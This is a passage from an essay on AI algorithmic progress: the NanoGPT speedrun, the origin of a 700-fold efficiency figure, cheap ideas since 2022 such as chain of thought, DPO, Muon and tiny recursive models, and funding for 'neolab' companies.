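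The average gain per record fell even more than the rate of improvement over time. The first 20 or so records cut the time from 45 minutes to 3, an average speed-up of about 15 per cent each. Almost 60 more records cut it to 1 minute 26 seconds, at about 1.3 per cent each. The big gains in this small, open contest lasted less than a year.

Most of those early gains came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the first 77 records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. Record 12, for example, cut the time by switching to a newly released software library. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimiser, which developers of much larger models later adopted.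 A third of the later records were inventions. The contestants quickly used up existing ideas and then had to find their own. One METR researcher sorted the records with the help of an AI system, and someone else might classify them differently.

The later gains do not appear to have become harder to find. In July, METR (2026) looked at records since January 2025 and found that the average speed-up per record had held steady, as apparently had the work behind each one. Interviews with two frequent contestants suggested that each 1 per cent of speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR had expected the cost to rise. A steady cost would put β, the measure of rising difficulty in the Jones equation, close to zero. But the evidence is thin, consisting of two interviews and an AI model's estimates of how long each contribution took.

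Whether $2,500 is a good price for a 1 per cent saving depends on how much the user spends on training. One run of the contest costs about 40 cents, so the saving is less than half a cent. On a run as expensive as GPT-4.5's, estimated at $390 million, it would be $3.9 million. Methods that speed up a small model often fail on a large one, but a laboratory could afford many failures at that price.

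The NanoGPT speedrun record plateaued in early 2025 even though easy improvements were still available. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is a contestant's account of coming up with most of the improvements that ended the plateau, after six months of looking at language models in spare time. It calls them "pretty surface level". Experienced people had missed them or had stopped looking. Nobody recorded how many hours people put in each month, so the plateau may only reflect a drop in interest.

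AI systems have also found a few overlooked gains. One system, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. METR gave AI agents more than $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, worth at most what a person would achieve with about $3,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test the newest models, which may do better. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for AI training, let agents make about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that fixes the model and the data. The agents were good at searching for settings and combining methods, but they needed new records from people to keep improving. So far, agents have done more to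 make the remaining gains cheaper to collect than to supply new ones.

### Where the 700-fold figure comes from

Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain for GPT-2-level models between 2019 and 2026. This gain is a fall in training time, and they name no source for it. The figure very probably comes from their co-author Parker Whitfill. METR cites his estimate that training a GPT-2-level model on the same hardware became 707 times faster.

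Whitfill's estimate measures time, which can fall without any drop in the number of calculations. Some of the gain came from getting more work out of each chip, for example by storing numbers in a shorter format. Gundlach separately estimated that the cost had fallen only about 75-fold. The two agree much better on the number of calculations, which fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Better use of the chips accounts for the remaining factor of about 20 in Whitfill's estimate.

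The gain in efficiency at this size was therefore closer to 30-fold than 700-fold, if compute is measured in calculations. A gain of 1.6- or 1.7-fold a year is close to the 1.5-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, and well below the 2.5-fold they found for the largest. Applying the 700-fold figure to the leading laboratories would mix up two kinds of gain and two sizes of model.

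The figure does show how much progress depends on people's attention. If Whitfill's estimate ends with the record of March 2026, the original recipe would have taken about 17 hours on the contest's machines. That would mean training became about 23 times faster in the five years before the contest, compared with 31 times faster in the 22 months after it began. Many of the methods had been available for years, but hardly anyone had tried to combine them for a model this small.

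### Failures, secrets and scale

Neither sample includes the cost of the ideas that failed, because Barnett counted the experiments that researchers reported and the contest lists only record-setting entries.

Leaving out failures distorts the trend only if the failure rate changes. If one idea in five had worked in 2017 and one in twenty in 2024, the compute per success would have grown about 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. That would be evidence that the easy gains are running out, but nobody outside the laboratories could see it. Barnett also leaves out most of the later tests, in which developers check that an idea still works on a large model. These tests can use much more compute than the original experiments.

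Barnett's list also omits secret methods, because Barnett could draw only on open models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on whether developers with little compute can catch up with the leaders, assumes for simplicity that every developer benefits from better algorithms, but concedes that a leading company may keep some from spreading. Companies have the most reason to hide their best ideas, so a public sample probably understates how much research has found since 2022. The list also stops in 2024 and leaves out everything after pretraining.

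A good idea can also fail a small test. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM was modest in the smallest models, and some methods may do worse than their rivals until they reach a large size. A laboratory that drops every method that loses its first small trial would never find these. Comparing the slopes of two curves, as Gundlach and colleagues did, is a better test and doesn't have to take much compute. Their final experiments took three days on eight old chips. But each design needs careful tuning at every size, and people have spent years tuning the Transformer and much less time on its competitors.

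Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what follows if algorithms pay off only at scale:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 200 adds nothing more until the laboratory buys more compute. If capability works this way, researchers could seem to have run out of gains when they only lacked compute.

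Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they expected budgets to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for other methods and find them. The speedrun is a small test of this because its hardware is fixed. Contestants still halved the training time in the eight months to March 2026, but part of that came from using the chips better, and such gains end once the chips are fully busy.

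## Cheap ideas with large effects since 2022

Averages over many ideas can't show whether researchers overlooked a particular idea for years or could not have found it sooner, so this section looks at individual cases. An idea qualifies if it was published in 2022 or later, its cost is on record or follows from published facts, outsiders have measured its effect, and developers have either adopted it at scale or found that it fails at scale.

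Eight ideas come close enough to meeting the conditions to examine, though some miss one, and the two from 2026 are very new. All eight worked at least once, so they show that cheap gains existed but not how often cheap attempts succeed. Cost estimates assume $2 an hour for an H100, as before.

### Getting a model to write out its reasoning

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published a method called *chain-of-thought prompting*. A prompt is the text that a user gives a model, and it often includes a few solved examples. Wei's team included the working in these examples. If a shop has 12 eggs, sells 5 and receives 20, the example answer explains that 12 minus 5 is 7 and that 7 plus 20 is 27, instead of giving only 27. The model then writes out steps for the new question too. This helps because a language model produces one token at a time and can use the steps it has already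 written to predict the next one, which splits a hard calculation into several easy ones.

With this change, PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters, solved 57 per cent of the school maths problems in a test called GSM8K, up from 18 per cent. *Self-consistency*, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used, improved results further. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" helped on several kinds of task even without examples, as *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) recounts.

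None of this required any training. OpenAI charged 6 cents per thousand tokens for its largest GPT-3 model in early 2022, and GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. At about a thousand tokens per question, one run through the test cost about $80.

Later tests found that the benefit of reasoning before answering depends on the model and the task. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning. At one level of difficulty, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2 to 42.7 per cent but lowered that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, many models did worse with the prompt, partly because their reasoning used up the space they needed for an answer in the required format. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, was up to 36.3 per cent less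 accurate than an ordinary model answering directly.

Frontier developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write long reasoning without being prompted to. ARC Prize (2025), a non-profit that runs a contest of visual puzzles, ranked this development with the invention and scaling of the Transformer. If that is right, chain of thought has had the largest effect of the eight ideas, but much of the effect came from expensive training that others did later.

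In January 2025 a team led from Stanford University looked for the cheapest way to get the same behaviour. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and used three steps:

1. They collected about 59,000 questions and had a Google model write out its reasoning for each.
2. They picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and well answered, and trained the open model on those.
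3. At test time they controlled how long the model reasoned, by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to stop. They call this *budget forcing*.

Training s1 took about seven H100-hours, or $14. The model scored up to 27 per cent higher than o1-preview on competition maths. Budget forcing raised its score on AIME 2024, an American school contest, from 50 to 57 per cent, which is two more correct answers out of 30. The team soon made a second version using reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 instead of the Google model's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Leading models now let users set how much they reason, but there is no public evidence that s1 led their developers to add this.

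DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, became the best-known example of a cheap reasoning model. DeepSeek later reported that R1's reinforcement learning had cost $294,000. That training started from the company's base model, DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million, 19 times as much. Both figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments. The reinforcement learning was therefore an easy gain for a company that already had V3, but starting from nothing would have cost at least $5.9 million.

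### Simpler ways to train

Developers make a model's answers more helpful by training it on people's choices between two answers to the same question. In the usual method, they train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning, generally with the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the language model to give answers with high predicted rewards. According to *PILAF* (2025), a chip cluster has to hold four networks at once for this: the model in training, its original version, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the reward an unfinished answer will earn.

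In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that two of the four are unnecessary. For any reward there is a best possible model, and the relation also works backwards, so one can read the reward off the model. Apart from a term that cancels when one compares two answers to the same question:

reward of an answer = β × ln (its probability under the new model ÷ its probability under the original model)

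The constant β controls how far the new model may drift from the original. Developers can then train directly on the pairs of answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov's team called this *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) sets out its loss, which in words is:

loss = −ln σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected answer)

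σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Before training, the two models are identical, so both rewards are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.5, the rewards differ by 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, so σ rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

Rafailov's team tested the method on models with at most 6 billion parameters, a size that a university can afford to train. *BiasDPO* (2024) summarises their experiments, in which DPO matched or beat PPO, for instance at writing film reviews with a positive tone. DPO mainly saves memory and engineering effort, since PPO is hard to tune. However, Shusheng Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on conversation and code. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists further problems with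 DPO, including a tendency to learn quirks of the fixed set of comparisons, and several variants meant to fix them.

Meta used DPO to train Llama 3 in 2024, and the Allen Institute for AI used it as one stage of training Olmo 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full training methods for their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use DPO.

Muon, which came out of the speedrun, is an *optimiser*, the rule that decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of training data. For most of the past decade developers used Adam or its close relative AdamW, which set the size of the step for each parameter separately. Muon treats all the parameters of a layer as one matrix. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, describe an update that works like this:

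1. Add the new gradient, the direction that would reduce the loss, to a running total of past gradients, after shrinking the old total by 5 per cent.
2. Split the total into independent directions, each with its own strength, and set all the strengths to about 1.
3. Move the parameters a small step along the result.

The second step is new. If the strengths are 100, 10 and 1, an ordinary step would move the model a hundred times as far in the strongest direction as in the weakest. Muon moves it equally far in all three, on the theory that weak directions also contain things worth learning. Computing the split exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. The simplest method repeatedly replaces each strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

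The optimizer Muon made training 1.35 times faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, where one trial cost about $8 when the record was about half an hour on eight H100s. Jordan and colleagues also used Muon to train a model that matched GPT-2's largest version for $175.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested Muon at scale in early 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), its researchers had to add a rule that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, as AdamW already did, and adjust the size of each parameter's update. They then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens and estimated that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot later used Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Z.ai used it for GLM-4.5 (*Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States*, 2025). DeepSeek chose it for most parts of its latest model because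 training converged faster and more stably (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, now includes Muon.

Other findings are less favourable. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) found that Muon usually gets ahead early and slows down later, and that nobody yet knows under what conditions it beats AdamW. Some of that evidence comes from very small models. *EnergyCal* (2026) addresses sudden jumps in the loss when Muon-type optimisers are used on models that activate only some of their parameters at a time. Muon's extra computation seems to be a solved problem, since *DMuon* (2026) reports average step times within 2 per cent of AdamW's.

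Small developers can test an optimiser themselves before committing to it. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a comparison of the two optimisers on about 25 billion tokens for a Portuguese language model. Gradients were less than half as volatile with Muon, and the developers adopted it. The comparison measured how steady training was, not how good the final model would be.

### Small networks that revise their answers

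ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The first version came out in 2019 and a harder one in 2025.

In June 2025 Sapient, a small company in Singapore, published the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as two four-layer Transformers that share a design but start from different values. One, the fast module, revises its working state several times, then the other, the slow module, updates the overall plan. The network then produces an answer and a score that determines whether it stops or starts another round from where it left off, up to 16 times. Sapient compared the design to the way the brain works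 at different speeds, and reported a score of 41 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that HRM was impressive for its size. The model solved 32 per cent of 100 hidden puzzles for $148.50, including training, and 2 per cent of the harder version. But the two-speed design made little difference. An ordinary Transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about 5 points of HRM's score. Most of the gain came from the repeated rounds. Compared with one round, two added 13 points and eight doubled the score.

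ARC Prize also found that HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose label was not in its training data. When it solves a puzzle, HRM receives the new grid and the puzzle's label but not the example pairs, so it must have learned during training what the label stands for. Training on only the examples from the 400 test puzzles still gave 31 per cent, so most of the score came from learning those particular puzzles.

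In October 2025 a single researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal simplified HRM's design in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). The resulting *Tiny Recursive Model* (TRM) replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network. It stores the question, its current answer and a scratchpad. In each cycle it revises the scratchpad six times and then the answer once, and it runs three cycles per round.

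The largest improvement came from removing a shortcut in HRM's training. A network learns by tracing its errors back through the steps that caused them. To save memory, HRM traced them through only the last two steps, and its developers justified this with a theorem that applies only once the calculation has settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that it had not settled. Tracing errors through the whole last cycle raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard sudokus, from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent. HRM had scored 55 per cent.

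| Test (per cent solved) | HRM, 27 million parameters | TRM, 5 to 7 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 87.4 |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 5.0 | 7.8 |

Training for ARC took about three days on four H100s, which would cost roughly $580. The Sudoku version was trained on one cheaper chip in less than 36 hours.

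TRM has the same weakness as HRM. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that giving the model the wrong puzzle label reduced its score to zero, and that about 11 points came from letting it vote across many altered copies of each puzzle. The full training also needed far more compute than the ARC contest allows. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) stayed within the limit by training on public puzzles beforehand and adapting the model during the contest, which gave 6.67 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winning entry reached 24 per cent by combining parts based on TRM with a larger model. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by then, scored 37.6 per cent. No frontier developer is known to use TRM in its main models.

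TRM set off a burst of follow-up work. Several groups adjusted how the model behaves at test time. For instance, *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) starts many slightly random attempts and keeps the one with the best stopping score, which solved 98.75 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme. In November 2026 three researchers at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf published the simplest design so far. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merge the answer and the scratchpad into a single state, each part of which changes at its own fixed speed:

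new state = (1 − a) × old state + a × network output

Where a is 1, that part of the state holds only the latest output. Where a is 1/49, an output from 30 steps ago still has 54 per cent of its original weight. The model reads its answer only from the slow parts, so a guess in the fast parts can't reach the answer directly. With the same compute and number of parameters, the new design, STRM, beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme. It also scored 5.4 points above TRM's published result on ARC-AGI-1, but only 0.5 points above it on ARC-AGI-2. Glass and colleagues tuned TRM as thoroughly as their own model. Researchers outside the team have had little time to check the results.

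### A language model for $1,472

In May 2026 Sapient applied its looping design to ordinary language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters in 46 hours on 16 H100s, for $1,472. They reported that it performed competitively with open models that were two to seven times its size and had taken 96 to 432 times as much compute.

Besides the loops, they changed two things about the training. Instead of pretraining on web pages, they used only pairs of instructions and responses, and graded the model only on the responses. They also let the model look at the whole instruction at once, whereas a normal language model sees only the words before the one it is predicting. They tested each change separately, with roughly equal compute:

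| Model | Compute (10²¹ calculations) | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 billion parameters, graded on every word | 1 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| The same with both training changes | 1 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM-Text, 1 billion parameters | 1 | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 432 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 34.2 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 252 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 40.0 |

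The looping design helped, but less than the headline suggests. It added 9 points on GSM8K, while the two training changes added 27. Even the plain Transformer in the first row beat Qwen3.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, with less than a four-hundredth of the compute. It had none of Sapient's inventions, so the most likely explanation is the training data. Wang and colleagues trained on questions, exercises and worked solutions much like those in the tests, while Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3 learned mostly from general text and can do many things that these tests don't measure.

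Much of that data came from larger models. One of the collections, OpenMathInstruct 2, consists of solutions that Nvidia generated with a 405-billion-parameter model. The $1,472 doesn't cover that work. Wang and colleagues looked for test questions that had leaked into the training data and found a possible effect on only one of the eight tests. Sapient warns that the released model, *HRM Text 1B*, follows instructions unevenly and less well than similar-sized models trained to do so.

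Other groups have begun to build on it. *Mimir* (2026), a language model with under 2 billion parameters, uses the design. *LoopVL* (2026) describes an image-reading model whose makers first trained their own language model with Sapient's code and data. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) tested a close relative of the two-speed design, in which both speeds use the same module. Compared with a plain loop, this variant scored more than a point higher on three tests, more than a point lower on three others and much lower on a maths test. The version with separate modules, which HRM-Text uses, was still being evaluated.

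### Missed or newly possible?

| Idea | Published | Known cost | Gain first reported | Later tests | Use by frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | about $80 per test run | 18% to 57% on GSM8K | helps some models, harms others | yes, as trained reasoning |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | models of up to 6 billion parameters | matches PPO with two fewer networks | well-tuned PPO can be better | Meta for Llama 3; others unknown |
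| Muon | December 2024 | about $8 per trial | 1.35 times faster training | about half of AdamW's compute; lead may shrink late in training | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai |
| s1 | January 2025 | $14 for training | up to 27% above o1-preview | its makers switched to R1's reasoning | none known |
| HRM | June 2025 | $149, with training | 41% on ARC-AGI-1 | 32% on hidden puzzles; gain comes from repeated rounds | none known |
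| TRM | October 2025 | about $580 | 45% on ARC-AGI-1 | fails without the right puzzle label | none known |
| HRM-Text | May 2026 | $1,472, without making the data | close to models of 2 to 7 billion parameters | similar two-speed design gave no consistent gain | none known |
| STRM | November 2026 | similar to TRM | 5.4 points above TRM on ARC-AGI-1 | none yet | none known |

Judged by whether it works on old models, Muon could have been found at least five years earlier. It doesn't rely on large models. It speeds up the training of a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the techniques it combines are older still. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues came close in 2022 with an optimiser that also evened out the directions, but it added up the past steps after that operation instead of before it, and it performed worse than a well-tuned standard optimiser.

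It also missed the small looping networks. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, already had a loop and a rule for stopping. If chips improved at the pace Cottier and colleagues assumed, TRM's training run would have cost about $4,000 in 2019, so money was not the obstacle.

Somebody could have found DPO about four years earlier, since OpenAI was training language models on human comparisons by 2019 and the formula that links rewards to choices dates from 1952. But few people needed it until ChatGPT made training on human preferences a standard part of the business. DPO became an easy gain because its effect grew while the effort needed to find it stayed about the same.

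*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that chain of thought works only in models above a certain size, although that size has been shrinking. Wei and colleagues put it at around 100 billion parameters in 2022. GPT-3 exceeded that in mid-2020, so the technique became possible about a year and a half before anyone published it. Researchers probably found it as quickly as one could expect, given how few had access to such models.

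s1 waited only weeks. It depended on written reasoning from a Google model released in December 2024, which makes it the clearest case of replenishment among the eight. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the s1 work, complicates this by concluding that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model. If so, 1,000 worked solutions written by people might have brought it out in an earlier model. Training a model from 2022 on the same 1,000 examples would help to settle the question. HRM-Text likewise needed data that larger models had generated, though its loops did not.

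Researchers therefore missed some ideas and found others soon after they became possible. A small team can test the missed ideas without access to a large model, and outsiders found most of them. Of these, only Muon has so far had a large effect on frontier models.

For optimisers, the number of failed attempts behind a successful idea can be roughly estimated. In 2021 Robin Schmidt and colleagues compared 15 popular optimisers, out of hundreds listed in the literature, and found that none consistently beat Adam. If 200 of those hundreds each took $50,000 worth of somebody's time, the total was $10 million, which Muon would repay by saving 2.6 per cent on a single $390 million run like GPT-4.5's. On these assumptions, optimiser research was a good bet for the industry even with a failure rate above 99 per cent, though the people who paid for the failures get none of the savings.

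The same calculation is less favorable for TRM. The 2025 ARC contest drew 1,455 teams and 90 papers. At the same $50,000 each, the papers alone would have cost $4.5 million, and a better solver of sudokus and grid puzzles earns far less than that. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists five ideas that failed, including a version with more capacity and one that stopped as soon as the answer was right, but such lists are rare. For chain of thought, nobody knows how many prompts people tried before one worked, but each attempt cost so little that even thousands of failures would add little to the total.

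Muon's gain held from a model with 124 million parameters to one with about a trillion, after Moonshot made two fixes to the method. Chain of thought is still used, but models now learn it in training instead of being prompted for it. DPO spread widely in open models, but long reasoning still requires reinforcement learning, because the model has to try things out and learn from the results.

The looping networks have not passed this test yet. Wang and colleagues found that a billion-parameter version of TRM trained unstably, but they were comparing it with their own design and had cut its number of loops to keep the compute equal. HRM-Text has only a billion parameters. Its loops also make it slower to run than a normal model of its size, because each pass takes about four times as much computing, and a company with many users would need that extra computing for every answer. Training a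 version with ten times the parameters on ten times the data would cost about $150,000, which any frontier developer could afford. Either none of them has tried it, or one has and kept the result private.

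## Money for approaches other than scaling

A company founded to try unusual designs could train a larger HRM-Text even if the leading developers never do. Dozens of such companies have appeared since 2024. Well-known researchers have left Google, OpenAI and Meta to start what investors call *neolabs*, laboratories that do research first and look for a product later. Many of them promise something other than ever larger language models. They have the money to look for good ideas that the rush into scaling may have missed.

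Estimates of the money for approaches other than scaling vary widely. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counts 119 laboratories that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Radical Ventures, which has invested in many of them, counts more than 40 with $40 billion. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 laboratories with $23 billion. The lowest total, $11.6 billion, covers only the latest large rounds of ten companies and comes from the fund VC Cafe, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs* (2026), an Argentine news report.

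The totals differ mainly because "neolab" describes a kind of company rather than a kind of research. Leonis Capital includes robotics firms and companies that apply AI to science. *The Virgin Unicorns*, a column about 12 laboratories that have raised more than $29 billion and sell nothing, lists Project Prometheus first, with $16.2 billion, more than half of that total. Project Prometheus is Jeff Bezos's company for improving the manufacture of cars and spacecraft with AI, and nothing public suggests that it has a new way of training models.

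### What each laboratory changes

A stricter count includes only laboratories that change how a model learns, what it learns from, or the chips it runs on.

Flapping Airplanes, an American company, wants to train and run models with much less data and compute. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reports that it raised $180 million in January 2026, and according to Ámbito it then raised $1 billion from Index Ventures, Lux Capital and others. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes what is evidently the same company as having a couple of dozen desks, a few whiteboards, no product and a valuation of $6 billion.

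Radical Ventures lists it among the developers of *energy-based models*. These models score a whole proposed answer, low if its parts fit together and high if they clash, and then search for the answer with the lowest score. In a sudoku, such a model could change any digit at any time until no digits clash, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another. The search is the hard part because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

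Inception Labs' model writes text by *diffusion*, starting with a block of noise or blanks and refining the whole block in several passes. If an ordinary model needs 1,000 passes to write 1,000 tokens and a diffusion model needs 50 passes of the same length, the diffusion model finishes twenty times sooner. In Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, the firm's partners argue that the big laboratories are unlikely to pursue diffusion because their present methods are so productive. But Google showed an experimental diffusion language model in May 2025.

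TypeSafe AI's model Jev keeps the Transformer but returns probabilities instead of text, which is useful for automatic decisions. UA.News' *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at a $7.5 bln valuation* reports the company's claim that a third of the 500 largest American companies already use Jev, which launched only in September. The founders of Adaption Labs, a much smaller company, came from the Canadian developer Cohere and want models that need less computing power and adapt to each task. They raised $50 million, according to Fortune (2026).

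Three older companies also pursue approaches other than scaling. Liquid AI grew out of MIT research on networks whose units respond faster or slower depending on the input, and it now makes small models for phones and other devices. Sakana AI in Tokyo borrows ideas from evolution, for instance by combining existing models and keeping the best of the resulting models. François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, co-founded Ndea in 2025 to build AI that solves problems by writing short programs. A program that turns every example input into the right output has probably captured the rule, and a few examples can be enough to test it.

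AMI Labs and World Labs change what the model learns from by building *world models*, which predict how a scene will change instead of which word comes next. Palazzolo and Hornstein note in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors* that some researchers think robots need such models. Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research for more than a decade, founded AMI at the end of 2025. He thinks predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, since nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. His designs turn the present scene into a short list of numbers and predict the numbers for the next scene, so the model can leave out such unpredictable details.

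His group at Meta had already tested this. In June 2025 it released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot data, the model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in rooms that were not in its training data. It succeeded in roughly two thirds to four fifths of attempts, which is promising for so little robot data, but a factory would need a much higher success rate.

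Ineffable Intelligence, a British company, aims to train AI without human data. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. Developers normally pretrain a model on text and then use reinforcement learning, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Ineffable will skip pretraining and let its systems learn from one another in simulations. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. Go, however, has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and get a definite result from each. Ineffable's approach depends on building simulators that resemble the real world closely enough, and nobody has a comparable simulator for running a hospital or writing a good contract.

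Safe Superintelligence (SSI), founded in June 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, is the richest of these laboratories and the hardest to classify, because it has published no research. In August 2026 investors and journalists expected its first model within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a rumour that the model could change its own parameters while reading a document. Today's models have fixed parameters after training, so they forget a conversation once it ends. No release followed, and the only evidence was an investor's remark and posts by people who claimed to have seen the model.

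Unconventional AI aims to build chips that compute with the physical behaviour of their circuits, as the brain does, instead of simulating everything with exact digital numbers. If that works, any model would take less electricity to run.

| Laboratory | What it changes | Raised ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | not disclosed | 8 | 32 | none |
| World Labs | world models | 1.2 | not published | a tool that generates 3D scenes |
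| Flapping Airplanes | less data and compute | 1.2 | 6 | none |
| Ineffable Intelligence | learning from experience | 1.1 | 5.1 | none |
| AMI Labs | world models | 1.0 | 4.5 | none since its founding |
| TypeSafe AI | output | 0.9 | 7.5 | Jev, on sale |
| Unconventional AI | chips | 0.5 | 4.5 | none |
| Sakana AI | evolving models | 0.4 | 2.7 | papers and services |
| Liquid AI | architecture | 0.3 | 2.3 | small models |
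| Inception Labs | diffusion | 0.05 | not published | a fast text model |
| Adaption Labs | adaptive models | 0.05 | not published | none |

The total is about $15 billion, or just under $7 billion without SSI. The figures for Unconventional AI, Sakana, Liquid AI and Inception stop at the end of 2025, so the total may be too low. It excludes Ndea because Ndea has not announced a comparable round.

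### Companies that mostly scale known methods

Thinking Machines and Reflection AI appear in most lists of neolabs, but their main products are large language models. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. The company sells Tinker, a service for adapting models, and has released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion and aims to be the leading developer of open models. Radical Ventures classes Reflection under reinforcement learning, but every frontier developer now uses the technique.

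Both companies show how hard it is to catch up using known methods. In October, when Reflection was two and a half years old, its first open model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index of model quality, while fifth place required 54. Inkling scored about 25 on the same index, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

Jeff Dean left Google to found Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company wants to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, and its first round raised $1.2 billion, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). Automated research could replenish the supply of easy gains by turning up a new architecture or making tests so cheap that old ideas become worth trying. But OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate research too, with far more computing power, and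 FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to run mostly on other companies' models. Like Discovery Loop, Humans&, which has raised $480 million for AI that helps people collaborate, and Periodic Labs, which launched with $300 million to automate scientific research, have a new use for AI more than a new way to train it.

These companies and Project Prometheus have together raised about $25 billion. So more of the money that people describe as a bet on new ideas has gone to new companies and new uses than to alternatives to scaling.

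### Public money

Governments could pay for work that investors avoid, for example because rivals can copy it. NEA, a venture capital firm, says that developers of open models have reproduced every architectural advance of the past three years. So far most public AI money has gone to time on conventional computers.

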